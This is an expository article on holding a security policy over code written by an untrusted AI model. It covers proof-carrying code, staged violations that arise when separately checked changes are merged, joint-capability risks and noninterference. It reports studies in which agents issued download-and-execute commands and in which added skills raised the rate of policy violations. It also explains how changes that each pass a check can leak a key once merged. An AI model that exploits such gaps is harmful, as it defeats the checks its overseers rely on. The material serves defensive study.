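# Certifying each code change or re-proving the whole codebase: how to hold a security policy when an untrusted AI model writes the code

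## What a code certificate is, and a small codebase to test it on

A code certificate is evidence, sent or stored with a program, that lets a small trusted program confirm that the code obeys a stated rule. The rule might be that the code never reads memory outside a given range, or that a secret key never leaves the machine. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1990s for operating systems that had to run code from strangers. It now has a second use in checking code written by AI models. Philipp (2026) observes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that these models produce code faster than people can review it, and that much of that code is insecure. If a machine can check the code against a rule, people need to review only the rule.

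A shared codebase is the harder case. An untrusted AI model submits one change after another while people and other models change the same code, and the resulting code has to satisfy a security rule.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, introduced proof-carrying code so that an operating-system kernel (the code consumer) could run a program from an untrusted source (the code producer) inside the kernel's own memory. The consumer publishes a safety policy, a precise statement of what the program must never do. The producer writes the code, proves in formal logic that it obeys the policy, and ships the code and proof together. The consumer then runs a checker, a small program that goes through the proof step by step and accepts or rejects it. The checker does not have to find the proof, which is the difficult part. If the checker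 accepts the proof, the consumer can run the code any number of times without further checks.

One of their examples shows what ties a proof to a particular piece of code. A kernel keeps a table whose entries have two words each, a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry, but it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel starts the program with the address of the tag in register r0. Let rd(a) stand for permission to read address a, wr(a) for permission to read and write it, and mem(a) for its contents. Apart from a condition on 64-bit arithmetic, the kernel guarantees this much at the start:

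Pre: rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 + 8) ∧ (mem(r0) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8))

The user's program adds one to the data word where it may. It loads the data word and the tag, skips to the end if the tag is zero, and otherwise stores the new value. A procedure called the verification-condition generator, which belongs to the policy, works through these instructions and collects what each one requires. A load from address a requires rd(a), a store to a requires wr(a), and a branch makes the requirements behind it conditional. With the address arithmetic simplified, the outcome is one formula, the safety predicate:

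for every r0 and every state of memory: Pre ⇒ rd(r0 + 8) ∧ rd(r0) ∧ (mem(r0) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8))

The proof is easy because Pre already contains every part of the conclusion. If someone deletes the instruction that skips the store, the formula requires wr(r0 + 8) unconditionally, which Pre does not imply, so no proof exists. Attaching the old proof to the altered program also fails, because the consumer recomputes the formula from the code it receives and checks the proof against that formula.

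This is why the consumer need not trust the producer. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula points out that tampering with the code or the proof usually makes validation fail, and that if validation still succeeds, the altered code is safe too. A digital signature gives a weaker assurance because it establishes only where code came from, and a producer can sign an unsafe program. In a later textbook chapter, Necula has the consumer check three things: that the proof uses only accepted rules, that it concerns the policy the consumer wants to enforce, and that it matches the actual code. When the codebase changes, an existing proof may no longer pass the third check.

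The scheme does not depend on who or what the producer is. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, a 2026 experience report, notes that a guarantee from an independent proof checker is the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. *Vision Paper: Proof-Carrying Code Completions* keeps the scheme's division of labour. The model's provider, which has the computing power, must deliver each code completion with a proof of a chosen safety property, and the recipient checks the proof independently.

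Checking proofs was fast from the start. Necula and Lee wrote four network packet filters, small loop-free routines that decide which incoming packets an application receives, in 8 to 47 machine instructions each. Validating a filter's proof took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds on a 1990s workstation. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when their prover needed no human help. For a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop, they had to write the loop's invariant by hand, and Necula thought it unlikely that this way of producing proofs would scale to realistic programs. Language models have since improved the prospects for producing proofs. In the compiler experiment, Claude Code developed a substantial proof in the Rocq proof assistant, with its human supervisors giving high-level guidance and reviewing the proofs. That is one case under expert supervision, and it does not establish how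 much effort such proofs would take for a large codebase under constant change.

### What the consumer still has to trust

The consumer still relies on the policy, the checker and the proof's model of the machine. An error in any of them can let an unsafe program through with a valid certificate.

The policy comes first because the checker cannot correct it. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) let the adversary supply only the proof. The axioms and the statement of the theorem must come from a trusted source, or the adversary could prove something irrelevant. A policy from a trusted source can still be flawed. In *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel and Felten (2001) warn that a producer can prove anything from inconsistent axioms, so an inconsistent policy lets every program run. They construct a case from an existing policy in which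 an address is either readable or not, with no reference to time. A designer who wants to force every program to ask for memory before it exits adds two rules. A program may not exit until at least 30 words of memory are readable, and the host guarantees that a program can obtain at least 100 words by asking. But because readability in this policy never changes, words that will be readable later count as readable now, and a program that exits immediately passes the check.

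When an AI model writes the code, the policy must be protected from changes by the model as well as written carefully. Philipp describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs. A person reviews the specifications, and a software guard then prevents the agents implementing those specifications from changing them. He says explicitly that the guard protects a specification's integrity, but the specification may still be wrong.

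Necula and Lee's checker fitted into about five pages of C, not counting the verification-condition generator, which the consumer must also trust. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, puts the generator of one later implementation at 23,000 lines of C and notes that a bug in it leads to a proof of the wrong formula. Appel proposes dropping the generator and defining the effect of each machine instruction directly in logic. Appel, Michael and colleagues used this approach to reduce everything the consumer must trust to under 2,700 lines. Of these, 1,865 lines define what "safe" means, including 1,005 that describe what the processor's instructions do. Most of what the consumer must trust is therefore the definition of safety and of the machine's behavior, and the proof checker is a minor part.

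Such a description always omits something. Necula and Lee left out the processor's pipeline, cache, timing and interrupts, because a complete model would have been hard to trust and their policy did not need one. A proof over their model therefore can't rule out that a program leaks a secret through its running time. For a large codebase, the model is often a graph that an analysis tool extracts from the source code, showing which functions call which, or where data can move. If the tool misses a connection, the program can have a leak even when the proof about the graph is correct.

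### Repositories, and a program that keeps changing

The kernel in the 1996 design validated a fixed sequence of instructions and then ran that same sequence. Most software keeps changing, and its files are stored with their earlier versions in a repository. To make a change, a developer starts from one version, the base, and works on a branch, a separate line of versions. The lines added and removed between two versions make up a diff, or patch. A merge combines the branch with the main line, which may have changed in the meantime. If two diffs touch different lines, the version-control tool can usually combine them automatically.

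A project normally decides on each patch separately. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) describes how a collaborator writes or generates a patch and submits it as a pull request, which the project's reviewers then accept or reject. *Choir* (2026), a protocol by which many contributors turn mathematics into machine-checked proofs, adds an automated gate before review, because a contributor may be an unknown user running an unknown model. The gate compiles the submission from source in a fresh copy and reruns every check on the repository's side, using the policies in force at the merge base, the last version that the branch and the main line have in common. *ProofPatch* (2026), a review tool for formal proofs, has a similar gate for model-written files, which refuses a model that alters a locked statement against instructions just as it would refuse a person.

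Gates of this kind give the repository the consumer's role from proof-carrying code, but they don't specify which program a certificate covers. Suppose the main branch is at version P. One contributor's branch changes it to P + A, and another's changes it to P + B. After the project merges both, the main branch contains P + A + B, which may be a program that neither contributor has built. Each later merge changes the program again, and a certificate for an earlier version remains valid only for that version.

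The consumer can ask for a certificate about the change, which keeps the work close to the size of the diff. Such a certificate may claim more or less about the surrounding code. Alternatively, the consumer can ask for a certificate about the complete program after each merge. The complete program is the right thing to certify, but this may mean proving again what an earlier certificate had already established for thousands of untouched files. When a certificate about the change is enough, and how much of the whole-program proof the consumer can avoid redoing, both depend on the kind of policy.

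### Three kinds of invariant

An invariant is a property that every version of the codebase must have. Appel lists the harms that a proof should rule out: accessing unauthorized resources, reading private data, and overwriting valuable data. For a codebase with many contributors, three kinds of invariant cover much of this list.

A *reachability invariant* holds if no path in a graph leads from any source to any sink, where the policy specifies the set of sources and the set of sinks. In a call graph, the nodes are functions, and an edge from f to g means that f can call g. In a data-flow graph, the nodes are places where data can be, and an edge from x to y means that data can move from x to y. An example of a reachability invariant is "No path leads from the password store to the log file."

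A *capability invariant* holds if no component has a capability outside the set that the policy permits it. A capability is the power to perform a sensitive operation, such as reading files or opening a network connection. Necula and Lee suggest reading the entries in their table as file descriptors, which makes the table a small example. User code gets full use of its own entry and no power over the others. The policy must also specify whether a power exercised through another component counts. Suppose the component that formats reports may not open connections but calls a function that does. The component complies if only direct use counts. If indirect use also counts, the policy amounts to a reachability invariant on the call graph, with the component as source and the operation as sink.

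An *information-flow invariant* concerns what an outsider can learn. Its standard form is noninterference: changing the secret inputs changes nothing that an outside observer can see. Write P(x, s) for a run of program P on public input x and secret input s, and obs for the observable part of a run. Then noninterference requires

obs(P(x, s)) = obs(P(x, s′)) for every x, s and s′.

The condition compares pairs of runs, so no single run can show that a program violates it. It also differs from reachability, since a reachability check can miss a leak or report one that doesn't exist. Suppose a program sends "yes" if the first digit of a key is even and "no" otherwise. The observer learns something about the key, but a data-flow graph that records only copying has no path from the key to the network, because the program never copies the key. If a program instead multiplies the key by zero and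 sends the result, the graph has a path even though the observer learns nothing.

Even a seemingly strict restriction on output can fail to guarantee noninterference. One policy that Appel and Felten formulate lets a program send only packets identical to ones it has received. The program cannot put a stored key in a packet, but it could still leak the key by using its digits to choose which packets to forward.

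### Six nodes and two changes

A codebase small enough to draw by hand is enough to put the question. It is a service that signs documents with a secret key and sends reports about incoming requests over the network. Its data-flow graph has six nodes:

- **key**, the secret signing key
- **sign**, the code that produces signatures
- **cache**, a temporary store in memory
- **request**, the incoming requests
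- **report**, the code that compiles reports
- **send**, the code that writes to the network

The base version has three edges: key→sign, request→report and report→send. The cache exists but is not yet in use. The policy is a reachability invariant with one source and one sink, and it requires that no path lead from key to send. Checking it means starting at key and following the edges forward until there are no new nodes to visit. In the base version, this search reaches only key and sign, so the policy holds.

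Two contributors, who may be two runs of the same AI model, each start a branch from the base. Change A copies the key into the cache so that the service doesn't have to fetch it from disk each time, which adds the edge key→cache. Change B adds the contents of the cache to the reports so that the operators can see how well the cache works, which adds the edge cache→report. Each contributor runs the same search on the base plus only its own change.

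| Version | Edges | Reachable from key | No path from key to send? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | key→sign, request→report, report→send | sign | holds |
| Base + A | base edges, key→cache | sign, cache | holds |
| Base + B | base edges, cache→report | sign | holds |
| Base + A + B | base edges, key→cache, cache→report | sign, cache, report, send | fails |

With A alone, the key reaches the cache, but nothing in that version reads the cache. With B alone, the service sends the cache's contents to the network, but the key is not among them. Both changes pass. They edit different parts of the code, so the version-control tool merges them without reporting a conflict. The merged program contains the path key→cache→report→send, so the service now sends its signing key to the network.

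This is a staged violation, one that appears only when several changes, each acceptable alone, are all present. It can occur without malice, a forged proof or a fault in the checker. Merging B before A produces the same five edges.

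## Which policies survive when changes are combined

Changes A and B each preserved a reachability invariant alone but broke it together. By contrast, if both branches had satisfied a rule that no function may call the operating system's shell, base + A + B would satisfy it too. A policy *survives combination* if, whenever several changes each satisfy it on top of the base and merge without a conflict, the merged program also satisfies it. If a project's policy survives combination, the project can check each change in its own branch. Otherwise, it has to examine the merged program or adopt a stricter policy that does survive.

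A policy's class depends on how much of a program someone would need to see to demonstrate a violation. The questions below are ordered from the least code to the most, and the first one answered "yes" gives the class.

1. Is the text of one function enough? The policy is a *text condition*, and it survives as long as someone rechecks any function that several changes have edited.
2. Is one function enough, together with written descriptions of the functions it calls? The policy is a *contract condition*, and it survives while those descriptions stay fixed.
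3. Does it take a path through several functions? The policy is a *reachability invariant*, and it does not survive.
4. Does it take several capabilities, each harmless without the others? The policy is a *joint-capability condition*, and it does not survive.
5. Does it take a comparison of two or more runs? The policy is a form of *noninterference*. In general it does not survive, and some forms can fail even when a change only removes behavior.

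### Conditions on one function at a time

Suppose the policy requires the text of every function to satisfy some condition φ, such as "contains no call to the shell". If A and B edit different functions, every function in the merged program has the same text as one in base + A or base + B. All of those functions satisfy φ, so the merged program satisfies the policy. The same argument covers any number of changes.

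The argument assumes that each function in the merged code comes whole from one branch, but version-control tools merge line by line. Let φ be "a function that reads the key contains no network call". Suppose one change adds a line that reads the key at the top of a function, and another adds a network call at the bottom of the same function. The tool merges them without reporting a conflict, producing a function that was in neither branch and violates φ. Rechecking every function edited by more than one change catches such violations with little extra work.

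Text conditions combine well because they guarantee little. For example, a capability invariant that counts only direct use of the network still holds after a later change adds a helper function that opens connections for the report component. If the policy's author meant to keep the component off the network, the condition was too weak even before that change.

A *contract* states what a function may assume when it is called and what it guarantees when it returns. A checker can then examine one function body at a time, assuming that the functions it calls meet their contracts. If every body in the merged program has passed this check against the same list of contracts, no run can break a contract. The first violation would have to come from a function that broke its contract while every function it relied on had so far met its own, and the check on that function rules this out. This argument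 covers contracts about what must never happen, but proving that a function will eventually return requires a different argument.

Checking each change against function contracts can fail when one of the changes edits a contract. Suppose the signing service's status function guarantees that its result contains no part of the key. One change weakens the guarantee so that the result may include the key, and updates the only existing caller to match. Another change, written from the same base, adds a second caller that copies the result into the report, and passes its check against the old guarantee. The merged program leaks the key even though each branch is correct on its own. A linking step catches the error by comparing the contract each caller assumed with the contract in the merged program.

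### Paths made of edges from several changes

A reachability invariant has no such list, so each branch can satisfy the invariant because of conditions that the other branch removes. In the signing service, the searches in the two branches together reached only sign and cache, while the search after the merge also reached report and send. Neither branch contained the whole leaking path, which takes its first edge from A, its second from B and its third from the base.

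Testing the changes in pairs can miss a violation. If three changes each add one edge of a three-edge path, any two of them leave the path incomplete. In general, k changes can fail together even if every set of k − 1 of them passes. Removing edges never creates a path, so a change that only deletes edges cannot break the invariant.

No test that checks each change separately can identify exactly which merges are safe. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves this for pairs of AI agents, and the argument carries over to code. Suppose the cache has two slots. Change A1 copies the key into slot 1, and A2 copies it into slot 2. Change B1 adds slot 1 to the reports, and B2 adds slot 2. Merging an A change with a B change leaks the key if their slot numbers match and is safe otherwise. If a merge were safe exactly when both of its changes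 passed the test, A1 and B2 would have to pass because merging them is safe, and so would A2 and B1. But then A1 and B1 would both have passed, even though merging them leaks the key.

In the original version, one agent sends a number and the other runs a forbidden program if it receives the right one. Franco and Gershenson call an agent safe in isolation if it behaves safely when no other agent sends it anything, which is a weak requirement for an agent that acts on messages. A stricter test could require an agent to behave safely whatever message it receives. It would reject the receiving agent, but it would also reject many safe pairs. Tests of single parts can therefore be sound, but only by rejecting some safe combinations. Checking the whole system avoids these false rejections. Franco and Gershenson show that the safety of the whole system is decidable for agents with bounded memory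 and running time, although deciding it may take exponentially many steps. For a data-flow graph, one search of the merged version is enough.

The two branches of the signing service also relied on incompatible assumptions. A is safe only if nobody sends out the cache's contents, and B is safe only if the cache never holds the key. If the project had written either assumption into a contract for the cache, one of the changes would have failed its check in its own branch. Type systems for information flow apply this idea by giving each variable a fixed label, which turns a reachability invariant into a contract condition.

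### Capabilities that are dangerous only together

Some policies forbid a combination of abilities. For example, a component may read customer files or open network connections, but not both, because it could then send the files away. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models such rules with a directed hypergraph. Each *hyperedge* leads from a set of nodes S to a set of nodes T and fires only when every node in S is present. The *closure* of a set X, written cl(X), contains X and every node added by firing hyperedges until nothing new appears. X is safe if cl(X) contains no forbidden node.

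Three nodes are enough for a failure. Let u1 be the power to read customer files, u2 the power to open connections, and f the forbidden power to leak the files. The only hyperedge is {u1, u2} → {f}. Then:

cl({u1}) = {u1}
cl({u2}) = {u2}
cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}

A component with u1 is safe and so is a component with u2, but a component with both is not.

The closure is easy to compute with a queue and one counter per hyperedge. The queue starts with the initial nodes, and each counter starts at the number of nodes in its hyperedge's S. The algorithm takes a node from the queue and lowers the counter of every hyperedge whose S contains it. When a counter reaches zero, the algorithm adds to the queue every node in that hyperedge's T that has not yet appeared. It stops when the queue is empty. In the example, the counter starts at 2, u1 lowers it to 1, and u2 lowers it to 0, which adds f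 to the queue. A counter that stays at 1 marks a rule with one condition missing, which is common in code that a project merges before activating it. With n nodes, m hyperedges and at most k nodes in any S, each node enters the queue at most once and each counter drops at most k times. Spera therefore gives the running time as O(n + mk), which is linear in the size of the hypergraph. This is fast enough to run on every merged version of a repository.

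The framework is useful but less new than the preprint claims. Spera presents the three-node result as the first formal proof that safety is non-compositional when capabilities depend on each other jointly, but acknowledges in the related-work section that the phenomenon is old. It was already known in logic programming and in Petri nets, a standard model of concurrent systems, and security researchers have studied privilege escalation through combined capabilities for decades. Spera's new contribution is to apply it to the capabilities of AI agents.

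Spera also claims that this failure cannot arise in an ordinary graph, yet the merge of changes A and B fails in one. The two statements are compatible because Spera keeps the edges fixed and pools the starting nodes, while a code change adds edges. With fixed edges, if no path leads to f from u1 or from u2, holding both nodes opens no path either. But new edges can join into a path. The hypergraph can represent this if each new edge counts as a capability, so that key together with "the edge key→cache exists" yields cache. Changes A and B then supply two different preconditions, and their merge becomes a joint-capability failure. A team that applied Spera's claim to code changes could wrongly conclude that its call graph needs no check after a merge.

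One of the theorems contradicts the three-node example. It states that the gain from adding capabilities, measured by the growth of the closure, is submodular, which means that a capability never adds more to a collection after the collection grows than it did before. In the example, starting from nothing, u1 alone gains 1, u2 alone gains 1, and both together gain 3, so u2 adds more once u1 is there. Spera infers from the theorem that a greedy strategy, which always takes the capability with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible gain. This is also false. Suppose u1 and u2 jointly unlock eight further capabilities, while v1 and v2 unlock one each. With two choices, the greedy strategy takes v1 and v2 and gains 4, but u1 and u2 would have gained 10.

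A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe when any one member is removed. Checking whether a given set B is one takes only |B| + 1 closure computations. The first confirms that cl(B) contains a forbidden node, and the rest confirm that the closure contains none when each member of B is left out in turn. Another theorem in Spera's preprint states that this problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP, yet the theorem's own proof lists the same checks. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take far longer, since there are 2^n of them if a forbidden capability needs n ingredients and each has two alternative sources. Deciding on one merge doesn't require that list, only a single closure of the merged version.

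### Measurements on agent skills

The proofs show that parts that are harmless alone can be harmful together, but not how often this happens. The 2026 measurements cover agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an AI agent. If the agent can use all its skills in one session, it has all their capabilities at once.

Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and reports that 42.6 percent contained a step that needed several earlier capabilities at once. Such steps are common in ordinary work. For example, a travel agent needs both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. So the figure shows that joint dependencies are frequent, but it doesn't measure how many are dangerous. The preprint still lists results for two further benchmarks as "pending".

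Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) counted dangerous combinations of skills in *When Safe Skills Collide*. They collected 1,520 skills from the public registry ClawHub and searched each one's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and starting processes. Their policy forbade ten patterns, such as file reading plus outbound network access. Of the 1,520 skills, 651 matched no pattern on their own. These 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and in 47,075 of those pairs (22.25 percent) the combined capabilities matched at least one pattern. A scanner that checks one skill at a time would report none of those 47,075 pairs.

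Most of the matches were false alarms, because the search used fixed text patterns and could count a sentence in the documentation as a capability. To estimate how many matches were real risks, Wang and colleagues sampled 200 cases, each a flagged pair with one of the patterns it matched. Two language models judged every case, and a person made the final decision. The weighted estimate is that 18.2 percent of the matches are real risks, with a 95 percent interval from 11.3 to 27.4 percent. If the matches for a given pair tend to be right or wrong together, about 4 percent of all pairs are risky. The estimate depends on a single reviewer who had already seen the models' verdicts. The study did not look at groups of three or more skills.

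The researchers also tested whether agents act on such combinations by asking them to download a file and execute it. In nine trials each, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands every time, Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused. A control experiment with six models from other companies kept the request fixed and varied the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, in 12 with an unrelated pair, and in 11 with the pair that supplied the dangerous combination. In this setting, the combination did not make the models more willing to comply.

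Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoSA*, found that an attacker can make agents violate policies more often by adding skills that each pass a security check on their own. They wrote 288 tasks in recruiting, finance, IT and general business, and gave agents a pool of 49 to 73 skills for each field. The attacker could enlarge a pool by at most 5 percent, which allows two or three new skills, and could not change the existing skills or the agents' permissions. Across five language models and three agent programs, the share of runs that violated a policy rose from 35.02 to 58.45 percent. A scanner that analyzes whole pools raised the same number of severe alerts before and after the additions.

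A larger pool alone does not explain the rise. In one of the agent programs, adding the same number of randomly chosen skills from the same field gave a violation rate of 26.39 percent, below the original 31.94 percent. Adding skills drawn at random from the attacker's candidates gave 43.40 percent, and adding the attacker's own selection gave 54.24 percent. Zheng and colleagues ran each task once per condition and drew each random selection only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The comparison suggests that, in a repository that accepts changes from an untrusted model, the violation rate among ordinary contributions could badly underestimate the rate a contributor could cause by choosing changes deliberately.

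Neither study merged code, and their percentages don't carry over to merges. An agent can connect any two installed skills, so a pair is dangerous as soon as both are present. Two functions in a codebase interact only if some code connects them, which makes accidental combinations less likely. But a connection in code is more dependable once it exists. A language model may refuse to read a file and send it away, while a program with the path key→cache→report→send will follow it whenever the service produces a report. The blind spot does carry over, since a check that never examines the combined object cannot find a violation that exists only there.

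### Noninterference and pairs of runs

Noninterference can fail because something is absent, whereas reachability and joint-capability violations require a path or a set of powers to be present. A *trace* is the record of one run. An ordinary safety policy is a set of permitted traces, and a program satisfies it if all its traces belong to the set. Clarkson and Schneider introduced *hyperproperties* for policies that do not fit this form, such as secure information flow. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a program satisfies it if the set of all its traces is a member. Such a policy can require that one trace be accompanied by another, so a program that has the first trace but lacks the second violates it.

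Suppose the signing service adds a status bit to each report, and its specification leaves the bit open, so the service may send 0 or 1. Let s be one secret bit of the key. Writing each trace as (secret bit, status bit), the specification permits four:

(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1)

The specification allows the status bit to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of the secret bit s, so the status bit reveals nothing about s. Suppose a change sets the status bit equal to s. The only remaining traces are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The specification already permitted both, but an observer can now read s from the status bit.

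Computer scientists call such a step a *refinement* when the new version's traces are a subset of the old one's. Refinement preserves every ordinary policy, because if all the old traces were permitted, so are the remaining ones. It may not preserve a hyperproperty, because a set of traces can satisfy a hyperproperty while one of its subsets does not (Kestrel Institute, *Hyperproperties Project*). In the example, the policy requires that for every two traces, a third combines the secret of one with the output of the other. The change deleted (0, 1) and (1, 0), the traces that met this requirement for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Refinement does preserve the stricter standard form of noninterference, which requires all traces with the same public input to look alike, because removing traces leaves fewer to compare. But this form also rejects the original specification, because it doesn't allow a specification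 to leave choices open.

The problem affects changes that look purely technical. Mantel (2001) notes that developers want to verify a property once rather than after every refinement, but that information-flow properties do not in general allow this. He proposes special refinement operators that preserve them. Namjoshi and Tabajara (2019), in *Witnessing Secure Compilation*, point out that standard compiler optimizations preserve a program's input-output behavior but can still weaken its security. An optimizer may delete an instruction that overwrites a key in memory, for example, because the program never reads that memory again. Proving that a change preserves the program's results is therefore not enough to show that it keeps secrets safe. Their remedy resembles proof-carrying code: the compiler can generate a witness that the transformation has preserved the security property.

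Noninterference can also fail when two changes each add an output that is harmless on its own. Suppose the service already draws a random bit r internally. One change publishes s ⊕ r, the exclusive or of the secret bit s and r, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. An observer who does not know r learns nothing from it. Another change publishes r, which is unrelated to the key. After the merge, the observer has both values and can calculate s. A noninterference check would correctly pass each change in its own branch, but a reachability check would have stopped the first change because it creates a path from the key to the network.

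In the 1980s and 1990s, security researchers studied how complete systems combine, because they wanted to build secure networks from separately verified components. Connecting two systems that each satisfy noninterference can produce one that does not, a result that Wang and colleagues trace to McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). Two message counters show how this can happen. Component C receives secret messages, sends any number of secret replies, and finally publishes whether the total number of messages it received and sent is odd or even. Because C can send any number of replies, the published value reveals nothing about the messages it received. Component D works the same way. If C and D send all their replies to each other, and C also receives h secret messages from outside, then C's total is h + c + d and D's is c + d, where c and d are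 the numbers of replies that C and D send. An observer who compares the two published values learns whether h is odd or even.

The leak depends on the loop between the components. If D sends its replies to an outside recipient, C's total is h + c and D's is c + d. Comparing them gives the parity of h + d, but the observer doesn't know d. This agrees with McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is composable without feedback. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proves the conjecture and gives a method of composition that preserves noninterference when there is feedback.

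Another solution is to require more of each component. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes restrictiveness, a property that limits what a user can infer about sensitive information. Any collection of restrictive systems remains restrictive when hooked together. McLean worked on a general theory of such properties, and his strongest definition, separability, also survives composition. It requires secret and public activity to behave like two independent systems, so that every secret trace is compatible with every public one. *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* calls this requirement unrealistic in practice. In the signing service, for example, the public signatures have to depend on the secret key.

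These theorems apply only partly to a repository, because they concern finished components that exchange messages through known channels. A change that adds a separate module with a defined interface may fit that description. No theorem about connecting components covers the two changes that published s ⊕ r and r, because both used a variable inside the same component.

Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993), in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems*, object that composable properties can require more of each component than necessary, since each has to be secure in any surroundings. They propose to take the actual connections into account, with conditions on what each component relies on and what it guarantees. Noninterference then becomes a contract condition and needs the same agreement about contracts after a merge. Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow, in *Proving Concurrent Noninterference*,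 give an algorithm for a small programming language with parallel processes. It proves noninterference from conditions on the program's syntax, combining the results for the parts into a result for the whole. They compare several versions of noninterference, weighing how much security each ensures against how restrictive its syntactic conditions are.

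## What a certificate for a single change can claim

Change B adds the contents of the cache to the signing service's reports. A certificate for B can make one of two claims. An *isolated patch certificate* claims that the changed lines do nothing forbidden, such as reading the key. A *relative patch certificate* names a base version and claims that if this version satisfies the policy, so does the version with B applied.

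The isolated and relative claims are easy to confuse because both can be true of the same diff. B's lines never read the key, whatever version they are added to, so the isolated claim always holds. The relative claim is true when B is added to the original version but false when it is added to base + A, where the cache holds the key. The diff is identical in both cases, so a checker that looks only at the diff cannot determine whether the relative claim holds.

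### From one verified version to the next

Write Sat(P) for "program P satisfies the policy". Suppose a project has a whole-codebase certificate for version P₀ and then accepts n changes, each with a relative certificate. It has proofs of these statements:

Sat(P₀)
Sat(P₀) ⇒ Sat(P₁)
Sat(P₁) ⇒ Sat(P₂)
…
Sat(Pₙ₋₁) ⇒ Sat(Pₙ)

Sat(Pₙ) follows by induction, because the policy holds for P₀ and each certificate proves that if the policy holds for one version, it also holds for the next. A whole-codebase certificate for Pₙ would prove the same conclusion.

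If the base is safe, a relative certificate is no easier to satisfy than a certificate that the new version is safe, because the implication is true only when the new version is safe. The producer can save work only on the proof, which may rely on facts that earlier proofs established about the base.

A chain has more places to go wrong because it depends on n + 1 proofs, while a whole-codebase certificate for Pₙ depends on only one. If human reviewers wrongly approved one change in 10,000, independently of each other, a chain of 1,000 approvals would have about a 9.5 percent chance of containing at least one mistake.

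The chain also breaks if the project never verified P₀. An implication with a false premise is true, so if P₀ violates the policy, Sat(P₀) ⇒ Sat(P₁) holds whatever P₁ contains. A certified change can then add new violations as well as keep the old ones. For a reachability invariant, a more useful requirement for a flawed codebase is that no change connects a new source–sink pair. Let Bad(P) be the set of source–sink pairs that some path in P connects. If every change satisfies Bad(Pᵢ) ⊆ Bad(Pᵢ₋₁), then Bad(Pₙ) ⊆ Bad(P₀). The existing leaks may still get worse, because a connected pair can gain further paths.

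The main branch can move while a change is in review. If B's author proves Sat(P) ⇒ Sat(P + B) but the project merges A first, the next link in the chain has to be Sat(P + A) ⇒ Sat(P + A + B), which is false in the signing service. B's certificate is still correct, but it applies to P, and the main branch is now at P + A.

Two branches certified against the same parent leave the same gap, because neither certificate covers P + A + B.

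The last mistake is to accept an isolated claim as a relative one. An isolated certificate doesn't establish Sat for any version, so it cannot serve as a link, though it may look more convenient because it doesn't expire when the main branch moves. It is enough only when a separate argument shows that the policy follows from conditions on the changed lines, as with text conditions on functions.

Undoing a change needs the same care. A project can restore a complete earlier version under that version's certificate. But if it undoes one old change and keeps the later ones, the resulting program may never have existed before, and it may contain an edge that the old change had removed.

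### Cargo vet, a chain maintained by people

Mozilla's tool cargo vet checks whether someone has audited each third-party package, or crate, in a Rust project. Mozilla's *Recording Audits* describes two kinds of audit. A full audit covers one entire version of a crate. A delta audit covers the diff between two versions and certifies that the changes preserve a criterion, such as being safe to deploy. If each crate is treated as a separate codebase, a full audit corresponds to a whole-codebase certificate and a delta audit to a relative certificate.

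Mozilla's *The Cargo Vet Algorithm* describes how the tool combines audits by searching a graph. Each version is a node, each delta audit is an edge, and a root node stands for an empty package. A full audit is an edge from the root, since reading a whole version amounts to reading its diff from an empty package. For each criterion, the tool looks for a path from the root to the version in use. A full audit of version 1.2.3 and a delta audit from 1.2.3 to 1.2.4 are therefore enough to approve 1.2.4. Deltas can also run backward, so an audit of 2.1.3 and a delta audit from 2.1.3 to 2.1.1 are enough to approve 2.1.1. Two deltas from the same version lead to two different nodes. A version combining both sets of changes would be a third node, with no path to it until someone adds an audit that ends there.

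Mozilla's *Audit Entries* requires that the changes in a delta actually preserve the criterion. A diff with no obvious violation is not enough. Auditors are responsible for getting the context they need, which may mean reading part of the base version. An auditor of change B would have to find out what the cache contains before certifying that B may send it.

Delta audits can save a lot of reading. In sample output from Mozilla's *Performing Audits*, one upgrade requires reading a 10-line diff, while a crate with no audited version requires reading 2,033 lines. The tool calculates the possible approaches and recommends the one with the least to read.

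Cargo vet also permits an unverified base, because a project can list a crate as an exemption and use it without an audit. The search first tries to find a path without exemptions, and otherwise treats an exemption as a full audit. Mozilla warns that lingering exemptions can leave a project vulnerable. If someone discovers that a version fails a criterion, they can record a violation, and the tool then reports an error for any audit or exemption that contradicts it.

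The tool checks only that the auditors' statements form a path. Those statements depend on a person having read the code and typed "yes". The tool also validates each crate separately, so two crates that are dangerous only in combination can both pass.

### Proving that a new version behaves like the old one

Regression verification replaces the auditor's judgement with a proof that two versions behave alike. In *Regression Verification*, Strichman and Godlin describe regression testing as a form of induction, in which developers check an early version and then check that each new version gives the same outputs as the one before. A proof extends this check from selected inputs to all of them. In *Regression verification*, Godlin and Strichman argue that this can be easier than verifying one program against a specification, because nobody has to specify what the program should do and the comparison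 splits naturally into smaller ones.

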